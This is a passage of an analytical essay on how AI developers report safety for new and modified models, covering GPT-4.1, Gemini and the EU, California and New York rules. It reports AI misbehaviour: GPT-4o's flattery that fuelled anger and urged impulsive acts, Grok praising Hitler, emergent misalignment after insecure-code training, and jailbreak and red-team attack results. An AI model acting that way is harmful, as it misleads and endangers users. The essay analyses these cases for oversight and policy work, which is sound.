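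The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own, so their view that limited ability keeps the risk low is a judgment about Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Still, the reviewers were outsiders who had read the private version and had no obvious reason to play down the company's safeguards.

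The August conclusion rests mainly on inability, so it extends to a weaker model but not to a stronger one. For a stronger model, Anthropic would have to rely on safeguards or trustworthiness, the areas where METR found the case weakest. The conclusion may still cover Opus 5, because Anthropic found it less able than Mythos Preview to act without being noticed, although more able than some other recent models. It would not cover a later model that did better on tests of that ability, even if that model behaved perfectly in every audit.

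## Models released without a full safety report

Anthropic published a long system card even for the models it tested lightly. Other developers have sometimes published a short report, a late one or none at all. One reason they give for not publishing a separate report is that the new model is "not a frontier model", because they already have a more capable one. This claim depends on a comparison between the two models, but outsiders can't see the scores behind it.

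In February 2025, OpenAI's original system card for GPT-4.5 said it was "not a frontier model". *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reported that the company deleted the line hours later, for unclear reasons. The label made little difference for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI published the full card anyway. The card was useful because OpenAI had found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and rated that risk medium. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI called another model "not a frontier model" and did not publish a system card for it.

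### The GPT-4.1 release

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers through its API on 14 April 2025. According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the company said it did not publish a safety report because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Those two models came out two days after GPT-4.1, with a safety report. The argument works if o3 and o4-mini were below every danger threshold and GPT-4.1 was weaker than them in each dangerous domain.

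But OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o, the model that many customers would be replacing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 points higher on a test of software engineering. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI had judged GPT-4o's risks to be below its thresholds, and that nobody outside the company could tell whether the same was true of GPT-4.1. A domain-by-domain comparison with o3 might have settled this if OpenAI had published one.

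CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports OpenAI's fuller defence, in which a spokesperson cited the "plausible chance" rule in the Preparedness Framework and a 2023 statement that OpenAI would prioritise testing models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". OpenAI had revised the framework the week of the launch. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, accepted that people can disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but he objected that OpenAI had backed away from an earlier commitment and should have been clearer about it. His objection seems fair whether or not the new rule is a good one.

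In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users and gave all users, including free ones, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. It justified the missing report by saying that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as speech) or ways of interacting. This is a better argument than "not a frontier model" because it concerns how people use the model. But greater skill or weaker refusals can make a model more dangerous even if people interact with it in the same way. OpenAI was also making the model available to many more people.

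On 14 May OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a website where it posts and periodically updates test results. OpenAI describes these results as "a subset" of its safety evaluations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. The table compares GPT-4.1's scores on the hub, as VentureBeat reported them, with GPT-4o's scores from the GPT-4.5 system card. The best possible score is 1.

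| Test | GPT-4o, February 2025 | GPT-4.1, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| More difficult harmful requests | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Jailbreaks collected from human testers | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| StrongReject, a published jailbreak test | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Obeying the system prompt over the user | 0.68 | 0.71 |

OpenAI may have changed the tests between February and May, so the small differences mean little. The drop on StrongReject is harder to dismiss. That score counts only the most effective tenth of jailbreaks for each request, so it measures resistance to strong attacks, where GPT-4o was already weak. The hub was only a partial substitute for a system card, since none of the scores VentureBeat reported concerns weapons or hacking. It also came a month after the launch.

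A model that doesn't advance the frontier can still stay in use for a long time. GPT-4.1, for example, stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026 and remained available through the API after that, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

### What outside testers found

SplxAI, which sells security testing, published *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) eight days after GPT-4.1 launched. The company built a chatbot to advise wealthy bank clients, gave it a system prompt with detailed security rules, and ran more than 1,000 attacks in 11 categories on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. According to the company's summary, GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as often as GPT-4o with the same prompt. When SplxAI edited the prompt to follow OpenAI's advice for the new model, GPT-4.1 failed three times as often. GPT-4o carried out about 9% of requests that fell outside the chatbot's purpose, and GPT-4.1 carried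 out nearly 30%.

SplxAI suspects the cause was that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, which was advertised as an improvement. A business can tell a chatbot what to do in a few lines, but it can't list everything the chatbot shouldn't do. GPT-4o was better at guessing the unstated limits. After SplxAI rewrote the prompt from scratch, GPT-4.1 resisted most of the attacks, but CyberScoop reports that the rewrite took specialists four to five hours.

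SplxAI had a product to sell, and some of the failures were harmless, such as answering trivia questions or converting units. Still, a business that switched models and kept its old prompt would have ended up with a less secure chatbot. OpenAI's comparison with o3 could not have revealed this, because it covered GPT-4.1's capabilities, not how the model handled instructions written for GPT-4o.

Owain Evans and colleagues had trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. A day after SplxAI's report, Evans (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that GPT-4.1 did this substantially more often after similar training.

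Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that, after training on insecure code, about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with about 50% for GPT-4.1. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure-code training also reduced alignment in both GPT models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

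These figures describe models retrained on bad examples, not GPT-4.1 as sold. They are still relevant to its release because customers could fine-tune it through OpenAI's API. A system card would probably have missed the problem, since the researchers had only published the original finding in February. But Betley and colleagues found the effect nearly absent in weaker models, so it seems to grow with ability. GPT-4.1 was more capable than the model it was replacing, so the fact that o3 was more capable still offers little reassurance about this kind of risk.

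Some tests found the same problem in both models. Anthropic tested several of OpenAI's models in 2025 and found that both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would cooperate with misuse, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. OpenAI had published a safety evaluation of GPT-4o, so a report doesn't guarantee good behavior, but it does give customers a chance to learn about bad behavior before they switch models.

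### Late reports

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on 9 April that Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available since late March without a safety report. Google had signed a White House pledge in 2023 to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. The pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google was advertising as its most capable model yet and could hardly have called "not a frontier model". OpenAI also published no report for GPT-4.1, but it may still have complied with the pledge's wording because that model was arguably not more powerful than the state of the art.

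Google told the reporters that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A six-page model card appeared three weeks after launch. Google denied breaking its commitments and promised to publish a fuller technical report once the model left "preview", although it was already offering the preview widely to American college students.

Kahn and Nolan reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, had suggested on X that Google either hadn't finished its tests or was now holding back results until general release. Either way, the report came too late to help people decide whether to use the preview. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research agent weeks before publishing the system card.

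Developers may delay or omit a safety report for a model they label "preview" or "experimental". Google DeepMind's list of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that Google released it "as an experimental model only". These labels describe the developer's plans for a model, but people with access can ask it the same dangerous questions whatever the label.

### Short reports

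Google said in April 2025 that it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". For the Gemini 3 family, that report seems to be Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on severe risks. Google's framework covers weapons, hacking, automated AI research and manipulation, and its approach to misalignment is exploratory.

Gemini 3.5 Flash came out in May 2026 with a seven-page model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for training data, known limitations and safety policies. For severe risks, Google relied on its findings for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not reached any of Google's danger thresholds, and wrote that the new model showed no material gains in the relevant areas. It ran additional tests only for hacking, because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached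 an early-warning level there, and found the new model still below the danger threshold.

It makes sense to retest where the margin is small. But Google wrote that Gemini 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding", and those skills matter for automated AI research as well as for hacking. The card reports no additional tests of automated research and gives no scores that would let a reader check the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

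Gemini 3.5 had a model card from the start, but apparently no full report. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page listed a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro, and in late November the Gemini 3.5 Flash card still had its May date. Google counts 3.5 Flash as part of the Gemini 3 series, so it can consider its reporting duty for that series met. Google also decides when a series ends. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes another model in the series, based on 3.5 Flash, which was based on 3 Flash.

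Google limits drift in its severe-risk assessments by comparing smaller models with a recently assessed Pro model. It used Gemini 3 Pro as the reference for Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for both Gemini 3.5 Flash and the translation model Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. Ordinary content safety is harder to track. The 3.5 Flash card gives those results only as changes from 3 Flash, and Google warns that they are not directly comparable with results in earlier cards. Readers therefore can't add up the changes across releases to see whether small losses have accumulated.

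OpenAI reported more on its lesser models in 2026 than it had on GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers topics including harmful requests, mental-health conversations and jailbreaks. GPT-5.5 Pro shares a card with GPT-5.5 because it is the same underlying model using more computation per answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* (2026) treats the standard model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro and reports separate tests of Pro where the extra computation could materially change the risk. This is a good way to shorten a report, because readers learn what the two products share and where the difference might matter.

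### Reports kept internal

A developer can also write a report and not publish it. OpenAI keeps its Safeguards Reports internal, yet its framework lets the company treat a new model as out of scope on the basis of an existing report. When it cited that rule to defend GPT-4.1, outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was relying on such a report, or whether one covered the model.

Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. According to Nolan and Kahn, the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit let them withhold details that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information, though they were still supposed to share those details with their home governments. A working jailbreak is an obvious thing to withhold. But unpublished evidence can also be unflattering. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples that the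 public version left out.

### Three meanings of "frontier"

"Frontier" can mean the most capable model in the industry, the most capable model of one company, or any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The choice of definition matters for two models from February 2025.

| Meaning | GPT-4.5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable in the industry | No | Arguably yes | Dangerous gains by a company that trails its rivals |
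| Most capable of its company | No, on most tests of dangerous capabilities | Yes | Unusual strengths or worse behavior in a lesser model |
| Above a compute line of 10²⁶ operations | Probably | No | Skills gained after pretraining, and small models that learn from large ones |

OpenAI's 2023 statement used the industry-wide meaning. Under that definition, a developer that is always slightly behind never has a frontier model, however dangerous its models become. The threshold also rises whenever a rival releases a stronger model, so a model that needed a report could stop needing one within days. The word "overall" brings back the problem of averages.

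OpenAI defended releasing GPT-4.1 without a full safety report by comparing it with its own best models. This is easier to justify than a comparison with another company's models, because OpenAI can test both models in the same way and knows how it assessed the stronger one. The comparison works reasonably well for ability if it is made domain by domain, but not for honesty, resistance to jailbreaks or the handling of old system prompts. It also doesn't account for who can use the stronger model.

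A compute threshold is the hardest kind to dispute afterwards, which is probably why some laws use one. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, which a compute threshold doesn't measure. In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, Nathan Lambert estimated that GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much computation as GPT-4, and argued that its size made it a frontier model whatever OpenAI called it. Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Yet Kahn thought that Anthropic had taken the lead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that GPT-4.5 lagged behind that model.

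### The case for sparing minor releases

Google lists 16 Gemini model cards dated between February and early November 2026, several of them for models that handle images or speech. Testing whether a live translation model can design a virus would be of little use. Long reports that mostly repeat earlier ones also make it harder for readers to find what has changed. Requiring a full report for every release might also lead companies to release fewer small fixes, including some that make models safer.

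This argument supports running fewer tests and writing shorter reports, but it is a poor reason to publish nothing. Google's paragraph on severe risks in the Gemini 3.5 Flash card has little detail, but it names the reference model and gives a conclusion that someone could later prove wrong. OpenAI could have done the same for GPT-4.1 in a page or two, comparing its scores with o3's in each dangerous domain and with GPT-4o's on refusals and jailbreaks. It published some of those scores within a month. If it had done so at launch, customers would have known about the weaker jailbreak result before they switched.

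## What the law requires for new and changed models

Developers used to decide for themselves when a new model needed a safety report. The European Union has regulated this since August 2025 and California since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. All three allow a developer to rely on its assessment of an earlier model. The EU sets conditions for doing so, while the two states mostly leave the method to the developer. Members of the US Congress have proposed federal rules, but as of early December 2026 none is law.

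### When a changed model counts as new in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the most advanced models, which could do large-scale harm. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must assess and reduce such a model's risks throughout its life.

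Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and whatever the developer later makes from that run is still the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary, describes later development as "never a new model". A developer could therefore release five versions of one base model in a year and legally have only one model, but it would have to keep the assessment up to date as the model changed. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

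Read literally, the broad definition has the odd effect of giving some newly retrained models extra time to comply. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, and the Commission applies this deadline to a model's whole life. A developer could therefore retrain an early-2025 base model in late 2026 and still have months before having to comply. This probably matters little for the strongest models, which are unlikely to use a base that old.

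A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this threshold.

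This test measures the size of a modification, not its effect. The insecure-code training that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned used far less than a third of the compute of its original training. The Commission chose this threshold on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications. That seems to imply the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including fine-tuning by its customers.

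### Reassessment before a change goes on sale

The detailed rules are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It sets out a full safety process for models with systemic risk. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk isn't acceptable, the developer adds protections and repeats the process. The developer also sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI.

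The developer has to do this before it first releases a model, and again before it releases any deliberate change that materially undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. Examples include further post-training, access to more tools and more computation per answer, so a change can require reassessment even if the weights stay the same. The developer doesn't have to repeat parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

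The weak point is the word "materially", because the developer makes that judgment first. But the developer must also list in the Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the AI Office can point to that list.

A developer must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, with three exceptions. One exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework closely follows these exceptions.

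### "Similarly safe or safer" models

This part of the code is a formal version of the argument from an earlier model. The earlier model must first qualify as a "safe reference model", which means meeting three conditions:

1. It has been through the full process with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report, or it was on the market before the code came out on 10 July 2025.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
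3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The exception for older models is hard to defend. It lets a release date replace an analysis, much as 30 years of flying did for the Nimrod. Even GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a system card, might qualify. But the exception matters less over time, because fewer new models are as weak as those of early 2025.

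The developer then compares the two models separately for each risk. It must look for risks again and foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, including in the model's tendencies, safeguards or available tools. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison.

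This covers most of the six assumptions behind such an argument, and the benchmark rule prevents a good average from hiding a dangerous strength in one domain. It is weaker on conduct, because the benchmarks can be "light-weight" and the last condition concerns only known differences. A developer that has barely tested the new model's honesty may not know of any.

The code also seems to prevent small changes from adding up over successive models. A model assessed under the lighter rules hasn't gone through the full process, so it shouldn't be able to serve as the reference for the next model. Every comparison would then be with a fully assessed model or one from before July 2025. Samwald and colleagues don't say this outright, and a developer might argue that a process with permitted omissions is still a full one.

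#### What the developer can skip, and for how long

The developer is mainly spared outside scrutiny. It doesn't have to use independent evaluators for the risk in question before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its Model Report. If the comparison holds for every risk, it can also skip the six-monthly updates. It must still run its own tests and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

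Anthropic did almost the opposite with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 by skipping some of its own slower studies but publishing a long system card. The code's approach saves money and time, but outside evaluators are the people most likely to notice that a developer has ranked two models wrongly. Without a published summary, other outsiders can't check the ranking either.

The relief can end if the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. That is a long time at the 2026 pace of releases. Other duties may apply sooner, since a serious incident involving the reference model can be a reason to update the new model's report within a "reasonable" time.

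### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. Because the definition depends on computation, a company can't exempt a model by pointing out that it has a stronger one, the argument OpenAI made about GPT-4.1. But the law doesn't cover a dangerous model trained with less computation.

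A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Deployment includes giving a model to outside partners to use, even as a "preview", unless the main purpose is to develop or test it. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

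The California Legislature did not define "substantially modified". A large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. It can be fined for breaking its own rule, but it is unclear whether it can be fined for choosing a lenient one. It can also change the rule, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a rule. The law also leaves open when a retrained model is "new" rather than modified, and whether any of a larger model's computation counts toward the total for a model distilled from it.

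Under SB 53, the report summarises the assessments that the developer's framework calls for, and the law does not prescribe any particular test. If the framework accepts a comparison with an earlier model, the report can consist largely of that comparison. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although a reasonable mistake made in good faith is not a violation. A careless claim that a model is "no more capable" than the last one could therefore violate the law.

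The definition of a frontier model may change. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, taking into account whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The amended law closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original would have covered only models that also cost more than $100 million in computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version uses California's definition instead.

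New York also requires a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* indicates that developers again describe for themselves what counts as a substantial modification. New York differs in that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office might define "substantially modified", which would give developers a standard they didn't write.

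### Three imagined releases

Suppose a large developer follows the EU code and sells its models in all three places. Its strongest model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and last year's best took 1.4 × 10²⁶. Both have been through the full EU process. The developer now plans three releases:

| Release | European Union | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A small fine-tune of the strongest model | The same model; full reassessment only if the change is material | A report only if the developer's own rule counts the change as substantial |
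| A cheaper model that matches last year's best | A new model; full process, lighter if "similarly safe" | No report |
| A newly trained upgrade just short of the strongest model | A new model; full process, lighter if "similarly safe" | A report by launch, which may rely on a comparison |

The fine-tune teaches the strongest model to write friendlier answers to customers. In both the EU and California, the developer can probably release the fine-tuned model without a new report. The developer would still need to run some tests, because a small amount of training can weaken refusals. If it finds that refusals have weakened, it may have to complete a full EU reassessment before release.

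Suppose the model that needed less compute took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. This is realistic, because Anthropic once estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 2.8 a year, and 1.4 × 10²⁶ divided by 2.8 is 5 × 10²⁵. The new model is as capable as last year's best, which needed a report in California, but it falls below California's compute threshold while remaining above the EU's. The developer could use last year's best as the reference model, provided the new model matches it on each relevant benchmark, not just on average.

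The developer could also ask the European Commission to accept that the cheaper model isn't among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. This is the "not a frontier model" argument again, but here the developer has to prove it to a regulator and comply in the meantime. It also can't argue that its safeguards remove the risk. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. If the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's presumption wouldn't apply either. When a model is distilled from a parent model, the EU doesn't count the computation used to train the parent, so a small model can be more capable than its counted computation suggests. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing a systemic risk.

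California requires a report for the upgrade, however modest the improvement. In the EU, the developer could try to use its strongest model as the reference, but this could be demanding. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, beat Mythos Preview on two biology tests. The small gain on the RNA task might count as minor, but for the DNA test Anthropic would probably need to prove that its grading script was at fault or rerun the test. If the reference model was restricted, as Mythos Preview was, the developer of a public upgrade would also have to consider whether wider access materially raised the risk.

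### Enforcement

The EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test models, and restrict or recall them. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain safety staff who report a violation, since they may be the only people who can see that a comparison is wrong.

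The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said developers should "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

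By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are, a developer can't assume that monitoring will work as well on a new model as it did on an earlier one.

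Three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. These figures determine whether a model is above the EU's threshold and whether it is "similarly safe", so an error in either could go unnoticed as long as the AI Office relies only on what developers report.

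## Changes made to a model already in use

The laws in Europe and the US apply mainly when a developer releases a model or makes a change that it considers material. Between releases, developers keep altering the models that customers already use, usually under the same product name. They can do this in at least six ways:

| What changes | Example | Are the weights different? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes |
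| System prompt | Grok, July 2025 | No |
| Settings, such as thinking time | GPT-5.2, January 2026 | No |
| Routing | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Another model answers |
| Classifiers | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | No |
| Serving software | Several Claude models, August 2025 | No |

These changes can come close together. OpenAI lists five changes to GPT-5.2 between 10 January and 10 February 2026. It cut the model's thinking time twice, gave the default personality a new system prompt, and updated the style of its answers. The first cut also mistakenly reduced thinking time in a setting called Extended, and the fifth change corrected this after 25 days.

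A model given less time to think is probably weaker, so an earlier finding that it couldn't do something dangerous should still hold. The effects of most other changes are harder to predict.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. When it announced an update in August 2024, it told users that this was "not a new frontier-class model" and that it was still working out how to describe such changes in detail.

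The update that went wrong combined several improvements, including better use of customers' feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As with the Nimrod's modifications, the danger came from the combination.

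The updated model passed most of OpenAI's checks:

- Offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, including those of its behavior.
- In an A/B test, where a small share of customers get the new version and the rest keep the old one, people seemed to like the update.
- The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on topics such as suicide and health.
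- Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. Some were also worried about its tone and style.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. When good test results conflicted with a few people's unease, OpenAI relied on the results.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up ratings and had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the test. The test probably compared the new and old versions accurately, but it measured how much people liked the answers, which was the wrong thing to rely on.

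OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In its release note, it promised "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. But the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, particularly about mental health and emotional dependence. By Sunday the problem was clear. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

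About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so even a mistake that lasted only five days could reach many of them. An earlier finding that GPT-4o couldn't help build a weapon would still have been true after the update, but it had no bearing on whether the model would encourage someone's delusion.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, train the model away from flattery and let more people try updates before launch. In a second account, on 2 May, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

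These changes are good in principle, but OpenAI wrote both accounts and doesn't say in either how often expert testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If that happens at most launches, their unease is hard to act on.

OpenAI did catch a later problem quickly. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, after less than a week because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content. The update was only meant to improve the length of answers. OpenAI's record on its promise about limitations is more mixed. It listed known limitations for a voice update in June 2025, but its notes on the Instant models' updates in February, March and May 2026 describe better tone and style and don't mention any weaknesses in the new answers.

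### Grok's old instructions

A developer can change a model's behavior just as sharply without retraining it. When people noticed a rightward tilt in Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, the programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025) that changing the system prompt takes effect quickly and doesn't require a full update.

On 7 July 2025, at about 11 pm Pacific time, xAI changed some code that supplied Grok with instructions and accidentally restored an old set. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), these told Grok not to worry about offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. When the post was extremist, Grok echoed it. It praised Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and called itself "MechaHitler". The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled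 the chatbot.

xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. Its staff identified the harmful lines through ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing what changes. This is fairly good evidence about the cause, though it comes from the company with the most interest in clearing its model. Other models might also have resisted the same instructions better. A test of Grok with its intended prompt would have given no hint of how it behaved that day.

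xAI then began publishing Grok's new system prompt, which lets outsiders see deliberate changes. This might not have helped in July, because the old instructions came in by accident, and a published prompt is only useful if it is the one the chatbot is actually running.

### Another model behind the same name

Some changes affect which model answers a message. By October 2025, ChatGPT was sending messages that showed signs of acute distress to OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI then retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle such messages as well as the reasoning models did, and began sending them to it whenever someone had picked a non-reasoning model. This was probably good for people in distress, but anyone who used ChatGPT to test how an older model responded to a suicidal user might have been grading GPT-5 Instant instead. ChatGPT tells people which model is active if they ask.

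People who use a coding tool may have little reason to ask which model is answering them. On 12 February 2026, a subscriber who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's strongest coding model at the time, noticed that it was slower and felt different. The subscriber's log, posted in *Ask HN* (2026), listed a dated version of GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. One log is thin evidence, but the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes a message, apparently from OpenAI, saying that checks for cybersecurity misuse were rerouting some people and that OpenAI planned to add notices about it. A week earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had warned that the company's new classifiers might affect legitimate security work while it calibrated them, but had not mentioned switching models.

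Sending suspicious requests to a weaker model is a reasonable safeguard, but doing so without notice can spoil outside tests of the stronger model. A researcher measuring how well GPT-5.3-Codex could hack would have sent the kind of requests that trigger the classifiers, and might have published GPT-5.2's score as GPT-5.3-Codex's.

### Faults in serving the model

In April 2024, when customers complained that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that it was hard to see how it could have. In a comment quoted by Willison (2024), he explained that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same frozen model file and ran the same software.

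The following year, Anthropic found that a frozen file was not enough. Three bugs made Claude's answers worse between early August and early September 2025, and InfoQ (2025) summarises Anthropic's account of them:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. At its worst, in one hour on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A bad configuration on some servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the model's output. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 for nine.
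- A hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for those chips, interfered with how the software picked each next word from the model's list of likely ones. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Customers saw odd characters, broken code and poorer answers. Anthropic admitted that its internal checks had missed the problems for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. On 12 September it added to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that one of the bugs had also affected Opus 3. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality to cope with heavy demand (quoted in Willison, 2025), and nothing about these three bugs suggests that it did.

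These bugs mainly affected quality. But the same software picks each word whether the model is writing a poem or refusing a request, so a fault like the third could also affect safety. Anthropic had released Opus 4.1 only weeks before, after finding it similar to Opus 4. Even if that comparison was sound, it may not have described what some customers received in late August.

#### Claude Code in spring 2026

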